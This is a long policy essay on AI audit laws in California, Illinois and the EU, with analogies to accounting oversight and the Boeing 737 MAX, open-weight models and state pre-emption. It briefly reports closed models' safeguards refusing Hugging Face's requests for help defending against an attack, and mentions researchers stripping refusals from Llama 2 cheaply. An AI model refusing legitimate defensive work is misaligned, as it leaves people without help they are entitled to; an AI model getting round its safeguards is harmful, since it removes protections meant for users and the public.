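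Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California among the bill's opponents in January 2026. By then the bill had lost its liability protection, and TechNet, a trade association, objected that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". Fathom, the bill's sponsor, compared IVOs to the private bodies that set standards for company accounts and green buildings.

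The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the commission as it stood that summer. Its seven members would have been the attorney general, the president of the state accountancy board, and representatives of a large AI business, a small one, universities, civil society and workers. The commission would have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for models that went well beyond the minimum. Legislators removed the commission before the final vote.

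The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by January 2028. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it has to consult consumer groups and unions only "as appropriate". The companies therefore have a more secure role in the process than the people their products affect.

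Hiring an IVO is voluntary. A developer that hires one may pay market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a covered audit. In an earlier version, the audit checked whether a model met minimum requirements for safety and reliability, while in the enacted version it checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A company with good controls can still have a dangerous model, although IVOs must show expertise in assessing the risks of models themselves.

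In practice, the law is closer to a quality mark for auditors, though *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a first-in-the-nation framework. The mark could become valuable if insurers or large customers began to insist on it.

### California's register and the Illinois audit duty

Governor Newsom also approved a companion law that regulates auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. From January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit without joining a state register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not check their own work, negotiate for a job with a client during an audit, or assign someone who had a relevant job at the client in the past year. An earlier draft also barred them from working for the client for a year after the audit, but legislators dropped that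 rule, so an auditor may seek a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law does not require either of them to publish it. The report must state what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in its access. That gives auditors a legal reason to record restrictions that a developer might prefer to leave out.

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that similar requirements were proposed for the earlier California and New York laws but left out of the final versions. The Illinois law, SB 315, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year.

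Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's main safety duties, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework. The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive a redacted version.

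A company that fails to hire an auditor, or breaks its own framework, risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, $3 million is about half an hour's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A bad audit doesn't block a release. The main harm to the developer may come from the published finding, which customers, journalists and lawyers can use.

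The act also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Illinois cities can't add their own rules. Developers may comply with a federal law instead of the act, but only if Illinois designates that law as equivalent and it also requires independent audits.

### External evaluation in Europe and the White House Accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) commits its signatories to independent external evaluation of models that may pose the most serious risks. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for a developer that searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 working days is the code's example of an adequate search. A developer that finds no evaluator must take the added uncertainty into account when it judges the risk. Because so few evaluators are available,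 the second exception could matter a great deal.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Whether or not they sign, developers must meet the AI Act's duties, which the European Commission enforces. The Act itself does not require every developer to hire an outside evaluator.

The White House Accord leaves the details of external audits to the companies, although legislators might later write parts of the accord into law, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories will meet regularly to agree standards and best practices.

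In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her company sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who can perform them, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions.

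| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who sets the standard | Who picks the auditor | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (proposal) | Yes | The government sets outcomes, and private regulators set the detailed rules | The developer, from licensed regulators | A fine or a new requirement |
| SB 813, California | No | IVOs propose methods, and a state agency decides who qualifies | The developer | Nothing automatic |
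| AB 1405, California | Only registration, for auditors | Industry and professional bodies, plus any rules the agency adds | The developer | Advice to the developer, or removal of an auditor that breaks the rules |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | The developer writes its framework within the law's requirements | The developer | A published finding and possibly a penalty |
| EU code of practice | Signing is optional, but the AI Act is binding | Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it | The developer | More safeguards, or action by the Commission |
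| White House Accord | No | The signatories | The developer | The company is expected to fix the fault under its board's supervision |

The developer chooses the auditor under every scheme in the table. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that this is a serious weakness, and none of these laws assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common pool.

### One test or several

A common standard makes it harder for auditors to compete by being lenient. It also makes their mistakes more alike. Suppose that three auditors examine a model with a serious fault, and that each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

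0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. If they all rely on the same test, they succeed or fail together and the chance is 30%. Even a limited overlap does a lot of damage. Suppose that the auditors share their errors in a fifth of cases and make independent errors in the rest. The chance that all three miss the fault is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 8%, three times as high as with full independence.

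These figures assume the developer has to deal with any fault that any auditor finds. But under most of these laws, the developer needs only one auditor. If it could consult all three and use the report it liked best, it would benefit whenever at least one missed the fault.

| | All three reports count | The developer picks the most favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.7% chance that the fault escapes | 66% |
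| One shared test | 30% | 30% |

A shared test therefore helps when developers can shop around for an auditor, but hurts when every auditor's finding counts. The best arrangement would combine a common minimum test with further tests that each auditor designs, and would require developers to disclose every auditor they consulted. SB 813's separate minimum and advanced standards could have supported this mix of tests, but they were dropped along with the commission.

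The same problem arises when one evaluator serves every developer. If METR had a blind spot and each frontier company relied on METR alone, all of them could release models with the same fault. Hiring more staff at METR would not solve this if the new staff used the same methods. A dominant evaluator would also influence what developers optimise for, because they would learn what it tests for.

### Costs and the role of accountants

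Licensing can reduce the number of auditors by making it expensive to become one. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the register would cost California an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year, though this estimate is for an earlier version of the bill and may be out of date. If 20 auditors shared $5 million equally through fees, each would pay $250,000 a year, which a large accountancy firm could easily afford but a small research group could not. With 200 auditors, the fee would fall to $25,000.

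Audits also cost money, and large developers can spread the expense over more customers. Illinois largely avoids this problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less. Desai raises a similar concern about the cost to smaller companies that want to sell AI products, because customers may come to expect an audit even where no law requires one.

Accountants have an advantage under California's register. A licensed accountant who follows the profession's standards counts as meeting the law's rules on independence and reporting. Many of those standards come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). If the state agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state accountancy board instead of handling it alone.

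Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but does not specify which ones. In American accounting, this phrase usually refers to the standards that the AICPA writes for audits of private companies. Desai reports that the AICPA has launched a joint service with AIUC, the AI insurance company, which combines an accountant's examination of controls with technical tests of AI agents. The AICPA, a professional association, could therefore become the main source of rules for AI audits without any legislature choosing it. Illinois does at least require auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

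Accountants bring useful habits, such as keeping evidence and having a second person review the work, but they have no special ability to tell whether a model has hidden objectives. If accountancy firms win most contracts because they already have the right licence, companies may get well-documented audits that miss the most serious faults.

### Auditing the auditors

American accounting had a similar problem with trust in auditors. For decades, accountancy firms reviewed one another's work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The board registers firms that audit public companies, sets standards for them and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Most of its money comes from charges on public companies and brokers rather than from the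 auditors it oversees.

Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, found evidence in a 2016 study that inspections help. He compared foreign audit firms that the board could inspect with firms in countries that kept its inspectors out. The firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. But in 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

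The board was itself captured. KPMG, one of the four largest accountancy firms, hired some of the board's former staff and obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG then improved its paperwork for those audits, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. An AI oversight board would be at least as exposed to capture, because it would recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the evaluators and developers.

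The 2002 law also reduced the number of auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies over the following years. They also found the firms that left had generally done worse work than those that stayed, so some of the loss was an improvement. The largest clients already had few auditors to choose from, and four firms now audit nearly every company in the S&P 500.

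The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's five members and approves its budget and rules. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the commission has also been able to dismiss the members at will. The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the commission's chairman. In this case, Hobbes's regress of judges ends with the commissioners, whom the president appoints.

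California's AI register has much less power. The state agency may investigate complaints, but the law does not require it to inspect audits. A developer is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient. A useful complaint is most likely to come from the auditor's own employees, because the law protects them if they report misconduct.

### What happened when aviation officials delegated to Boeing

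In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Dario Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He called for qualified third parties to test powerful models and for government to block or reverse unsafe releases. The FAA is a strong licensing authority, but it also shows how such an authority can lose control of its own decisions.

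The FAA must approve every aircraft design before it enters service, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part. It has therefore long authorised manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing chose its own, and they reported to Boeing's managers in a unit that the FAA supervised.

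By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. In an internal Boeing survey that year, later published by congressional investigators, 39% of the authorised engineers who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down because of a signal from a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know enough about the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

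Delegation was only one of the causes. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and a dishonest company can mislead even an inspector who delegates nothing. But an agency that does more of the work itself has a better chance of noticing the deception. The FAA kept the formal power to refuse approval, but much of the knowledge it needed to use that power moved to Boeing.

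Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's approval, so one mistaken judgement allowed the aircraft into service around the world. After the second crash, China grounded it on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Regulators with their own power to refuse the aircraft did not prevent the crashes, but they grounded it sooner than the FAA did.

AI auditors under the new state laws would be more separate from developers than Boeing's engineers were from Boeing, because they would not be the developer's employees and could not audit systems they had helped to build. The two cases are more alike in who has the knowledge. If the US government began to license models, its small testing centre would have to rely on private evaluators, who rely on developers for access and explanations. Officials might then sign off on a decision that the developer's staff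 had in effect made.

In September 2025 the FAA restored some of the delegation by allowing Boeing to issue final safety certificates for some aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. This costs the FAA less than inspecting every aircraft, and it lets officials compare Boeing's results with their own. An AI regulator could similarly repeat a share of private audits, if it kept enough experts to do them well.

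### How independent a licensed auditor would be

An auditor under the Illinois law comes closest to meeting the third of the four conditions for an independent body, which is having knowledge of its own. It has a legal right to see the developer's material, which no evaluator has under a purely voluntary agreement. But it would still struggle to find records the developer hid, and the law does not expressly promise private interviews with staff.

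The auditor's income is much less secure. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer can pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire someone else the following year. The auditor in the earlier example would still lose the future profit that made leniency worthwhile. Longer contracts that a developer could not cancel without good reason would reduce this pressure.

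The auditor also depends on others for its appointment. A developer decides whether to hire it, and in California the state can remove it from the register, so licensing adds a second party that can put it out of work. The auditor has some protection, because the agency must give it notice and a chance to respond before removing it. SB 813's grounds for suspending an IVO are broader and include any conduct that reasonably calls its integrity or competence into question. An official who disliked an IVO's findings could try to use that phrase against it. Tocqueville predicted that a power to license associations would grow into a power to manage them, although nothing in California has yet borne this out.

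The auditor's power to refuse is the weakest of the four. An auditor can refuse to describe a developer as compliant, but it cannot stop a release. Under the early versions of SB 813, a refusal would have mattered more, because a certificate would have protected the developer in court. That protection would also have given developers a much stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier. A legislature that wants auditors' refusals to have more effect should therefore take the choice of auditor away from developers in the same law.

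## What independent laboratories, professions and local governments can decide for themselves

Independent laboratories, professions and local governments can make some decisions without a developer's permission, although each relies on things that others supply. A hospital that switches off a piece of software, for example, is making its own decision rather than judging a developer's, as an auditor does.

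| Group | Can start | Can refuse | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratories | Their own models, tests and research | Contracts that restrict what they publish | Donated computing power, and models that larger firms release |
| Professions and buyers | Standards for their field, and trials on their own records | To buy or use a tool | Suppliers, and staff who can test what they sell |
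| State and local governments | Laws, and rules for public purchasing | Tools for their own agencies, and some building projects | National law, federal money and what their neighbours do |

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Independent laboratories can seldom afford to train a frontier model, so much of what they can do depends on the quality of open-weight models. Estimates of how far these lag behind closed models range from three to ten months, largely because researchers use different tests.

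On the general index of ability used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in hacking and computer defence, where the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six or seven months before.

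*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, helps to explain why estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several scores in September 2024 that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The recent gap was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may have trained on the public questions or similar ones. The private figure could be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosts, which sometimes run them badly.

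All these figures measure the age of closed models that open models have already caught up with, so they cannot show how long today's leading closed models will stay ahead.

A model several months behind the leading models is good enough for much ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had been so lucrative for Anthropic.

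### What downloaded weights allow

A laboratory with a copy of the weights can study the model's internal calculations, retrain it and publish the results without negotiating access. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. The supplier cannot withdraw or change either copy.

After an attack on its systems, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It instead defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of work by the research firm RedMonk.

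Size limits who can use this freedom. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At four bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 13.5 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters needs 1,200 gigabytes, which takes at least fifteen H100 chips. Alibaba released models of both sizes but restricted commercial use of the larger one.

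Criminals are as free as hospitals to modify open models. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove most refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can recall copies of a released model, which makes release the clearest case of the unilateralist's curse. Defenders of open models answer that anyone building a biological or nuclear weapon faces practical obstacles that software does not remove. That answer is weaker for hacking, where a capable model can write malicious code at almost no cost.

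The lag between open and closed models also limits what closed developers can achieve by withholding a model. If open models stay six or seven months behind in hacking ability, a company that withholds a dangerous model gives defenders about that long to fix their software. After that, safety depends on whether the laboratories that catch up also withhold their models.

Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, describe how EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, publicly debated the dangers of a model similar to GPT-3 while training and releasing it. They also warn that if a collective votes on whether to pursue a dangerous technique, it has to tell the voters about the technique, and any of them could leak it.

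### Borrowed computers and borrowed models

EleutherAI trained its early models on computing power donated by Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, secured $152 million for fully open models, about half of it from Nvidia. These donors may not have influenced the research, but a laboratory that cannot replace its donors has a reason to avoid offending them.

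In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) says she once thought universities should govern AI, but changed her mind because leading ones increasingly depend on frontier developers for computing power and research credits. She calls this a "conflict of position", since a university that relies on a company for its work is badly placed to write rules for that company. She gives no figures for how common this is.

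Stanger instead proposes using public libraries, which have local boards and already share catalogues without a company in control. Each could run a small AI system trained on its own collections, for a fixed term that the board must vote to renew. She estimates that starting with 100 to 150 civic institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. A library could set its system's purpose and switch it off. But it would probably build on a model released by a larger organisation, so it would still depend on that organisation's decision to publish.

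Makers of open models also depend on others. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays reports that Zhipu postponed releases after losing access to chips. Closed developers are also making it harder to train rival models on their models' answers. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. Companies can also stop publishing weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark, the successor to its open Llama models, or tighten their terms, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

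### Protecting researchers who look for flaws

Researchers who lack a developer's permission usually test closed models as ordinary customers. The terms of use often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing their account or facing a lawsuit.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe harbour. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts either. A university or other independent body could decide who qualifies, so that companies do not choose who evaluates them. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the idea.

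In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers would describe each flaw on a standard form, with the version tested and the steps needed to reproduce it. A shared centre would then pass the report to every affected developer, because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others.

Uptake has been partial. Anthropic began paying invited outsiders to find ways past its safeguards in 2024. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour that its clients can adopt. But in October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt this research from the law against breaking digital locks, because it considered account suspensions and terms of use the real obstacles.

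The European code of practice contains the strongest commitment to independent evaluators. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days. But developers set the criteria for admitting these evaluators, so the promise gives less protection to an uninvited student with an ordinary account.

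### A hospital that switched off its software

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, also sells a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, Covid-19 patients began to set off large numbers of false alarms at the University of Michigan's hospital, and the hospital's committee in charge of clinical AI shut the tool down.

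University researchers then published a test of the tool on about 38,000 earlier hospital stays. The tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the study, but in 2022 it revised the tool and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

The hospital could act because it had its own records, specialists who could analyse them and a committee with the power to refuse. Its doctors could also diagnose sepsis without the tool. Many hospitals are less able to do this. Paige Nong and colleagues found that only 61% of American hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had checked the models' accuracy on local data.

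Professional bodies influence these choices mainly by deciding who is held responsible for mistakes. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor remains responsible for care when using AI. A malpractice insurer could also charge doctors more to cover care that relies on an untested tool. These pressures give doctors a reason to ask questions about the tools they use, but don't give them a way to find the answers.

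Sepsis warnings are also relatively easy to check, because doctors soon learn whether a warning was right. A general-purpose model that drafts letters, summarises records and suggests treatments can fail in many more ways, and its supplier may replace the version the hospital tested.

### Benchmarks from outside government and industry

*Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking* (Jensen and Reynolds, 2025) argues that universities, think tanks and community groups should build AI tests for the fields they know. Jensen and Reynolds, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, see such testing as a modern form of the associations that Tocqueville admired. They ask Congress to support independent tests and to experiment with legal incentives for AI companies to cooperate. Above all, they want charitable foundations to fund the work together, so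 that neither government nor industry controls it.

One benchmark covers foreign-policy crises. Three models, DeepSeek V2, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B, recommended force more readily than others, especially when advising countries such as the United States and Britain rather than China or Russia. All three are open-weight, so a sceptic could download them and repeat the test. A ministry choosing software to advise its analysts would want to know about this tendency, and a general test of reasoning would probably miss it.

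Jensen and Reynolds want testing to be transparent, but developers can train on questions that testers publish. In the LessWrong comparison, open models looked roughly twice as far behind when the questions were private, which suggests the effect could be large. A civic group could publish its methods and some example questions while keeping the other questions secret, but outsiders would then have to trust it more.

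Money is the other difficulty. CSIS's *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up* asks the Trump administration to fund such benchmarks, and CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* proposes military tests built with partners including government and industry. Both proposals would bring expertise and money, but also the influence that the original proposal was meant to avoid. *Civil Society* (Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro, 2025) lists lasting, independent resources among the main needs of such groups, along with shared methods that make their results comparable.

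A profession can make a benchmark binding by requiring a minimum score, and buyers can do the same by writing one into their contracts. Without such a requirement, a benchmark does not stop anyone from buying a bad tool.

### States as places to test rules

In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made the same case for state AI laws at a Washington panel in December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that states can try different approaches and Congress can copy the ones that work. He would have the national government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

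People can learn from a state's experiment with AI law only if the law takes effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, with a version that relies mainly on notices to the public. Nobody will find out whether the original would have prevented much discrimination, or what it would have cost.

Companies object to following many sets of rules. If adapting to one state's law costs $100,000, adapting to fifty different laws costs $5 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with sales of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a company with sales of $10 million.

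The cost is lower when state laws differ only in strictness, because a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. Complying with conflicting laws is harder. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the panel that some laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, an estimate that depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, only 131 of which became law.

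Cities and counties can also refuse some AI tools and data centres, though a neighbouring jurisdiction may undo the refusal. San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, but The Washington Post later reported that its police had asked other forces to run searches for them. In 2025 Tucson's council rejected a large data centre, and the developer then pursued it outside the city with a design that used less water.

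### Where federal pre-emption stands

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

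An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had settled the question by late November.

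The administration has also stopped a state bill without overriding the state's legal authority. Fiefia's bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, passed a Utah House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that in February the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Utah's legislators could still have passed it, but they chose not to defy a president of their own party.

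A bipartisan House draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, announced a change to "floor" pre-emption, which would let stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

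A federal floor is simple to apply when laws differ only in degree. If federal law required incident reports within 15 days, a state could still require them within seven. But if one law required a yearly audit and the other required public incident reports, someone, probably a federal judge, would have to decide which was more protective. Even a floor would therefore move some decisions to the centre.

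The bill would also preserve states' control over their own purchasing, so a state that could no longer require developers to hire an auditor might still refuse to buy from developers that hadn't. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

### When refusals restrain a developer

The Cosmos Institute hoped that many demanding customers would restrain the few companies that build frontier models. Epic's change of advice shows that this can happen, but one dissatisfied customer is not enough. Suppose that each of the forty hospitals using Tern, the invented X-ray model, pays $100,000 a year, and that repairing a fault would cost the developer $1 million. Losing one hospital would cost the developer less that year than the repair, but losing eleven would cost it $1.1 million. A professional body can get hospitals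 to act together by publishing one test and asking its members to insist on it.

The developer must also believe that the hospitals will leave. A hospital can credibly threaten to leave if it has tried an alternative, has kept staff who can work without the tool, and can take its data elsewhere. Stanger therefore treats portability, the ability to move one's accumulated history to another provider, as the condition for all other rights. From July 2027, Utah will require social media services to let users move their data to rivals, and a state legislature could write a similar rule for AI services.

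Customers do switch between AI models. According to @IT, RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch easily, so the figure is weak evidence about hospitals or banks. Price may also have driven much of the change, since Kimi K3 cost about a third as much as Fable 5. Switching to a cheaper model puts pressure on prices but does not necessarily make anyone more careful.

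Competing products can also offer less choice than they appear to if they are built on the same model. Two products that read scans using the same model would tend to miss the same tumours, just as auditors who use the same test would tend to miss the same problems. A patient who sought a second opinion at a hospital using the other product might therefore gain little. Both products would also stop working if the model's supplier or a government withdrew the model.

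Open weights are the best protection against that kind of withdrawal, but a small group of companies also makes the strongest open models. Nearly all of these companies are Chinese, and in July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American firms from using their models. More than 200 companies backed a letter against restrictions on open models. A hospital that had already downloaded a model would keep its copy, though a ban could make it illegal to use. Without updates, a copy three months behind the frontier when downloaded would be fifteen months behind a year later.

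Customers have the least influence over models that developers keep for themselves. If a company trains a system only to speed up its own research, hospitals, professions and state agencies cannot influence it by refusing to buy it.
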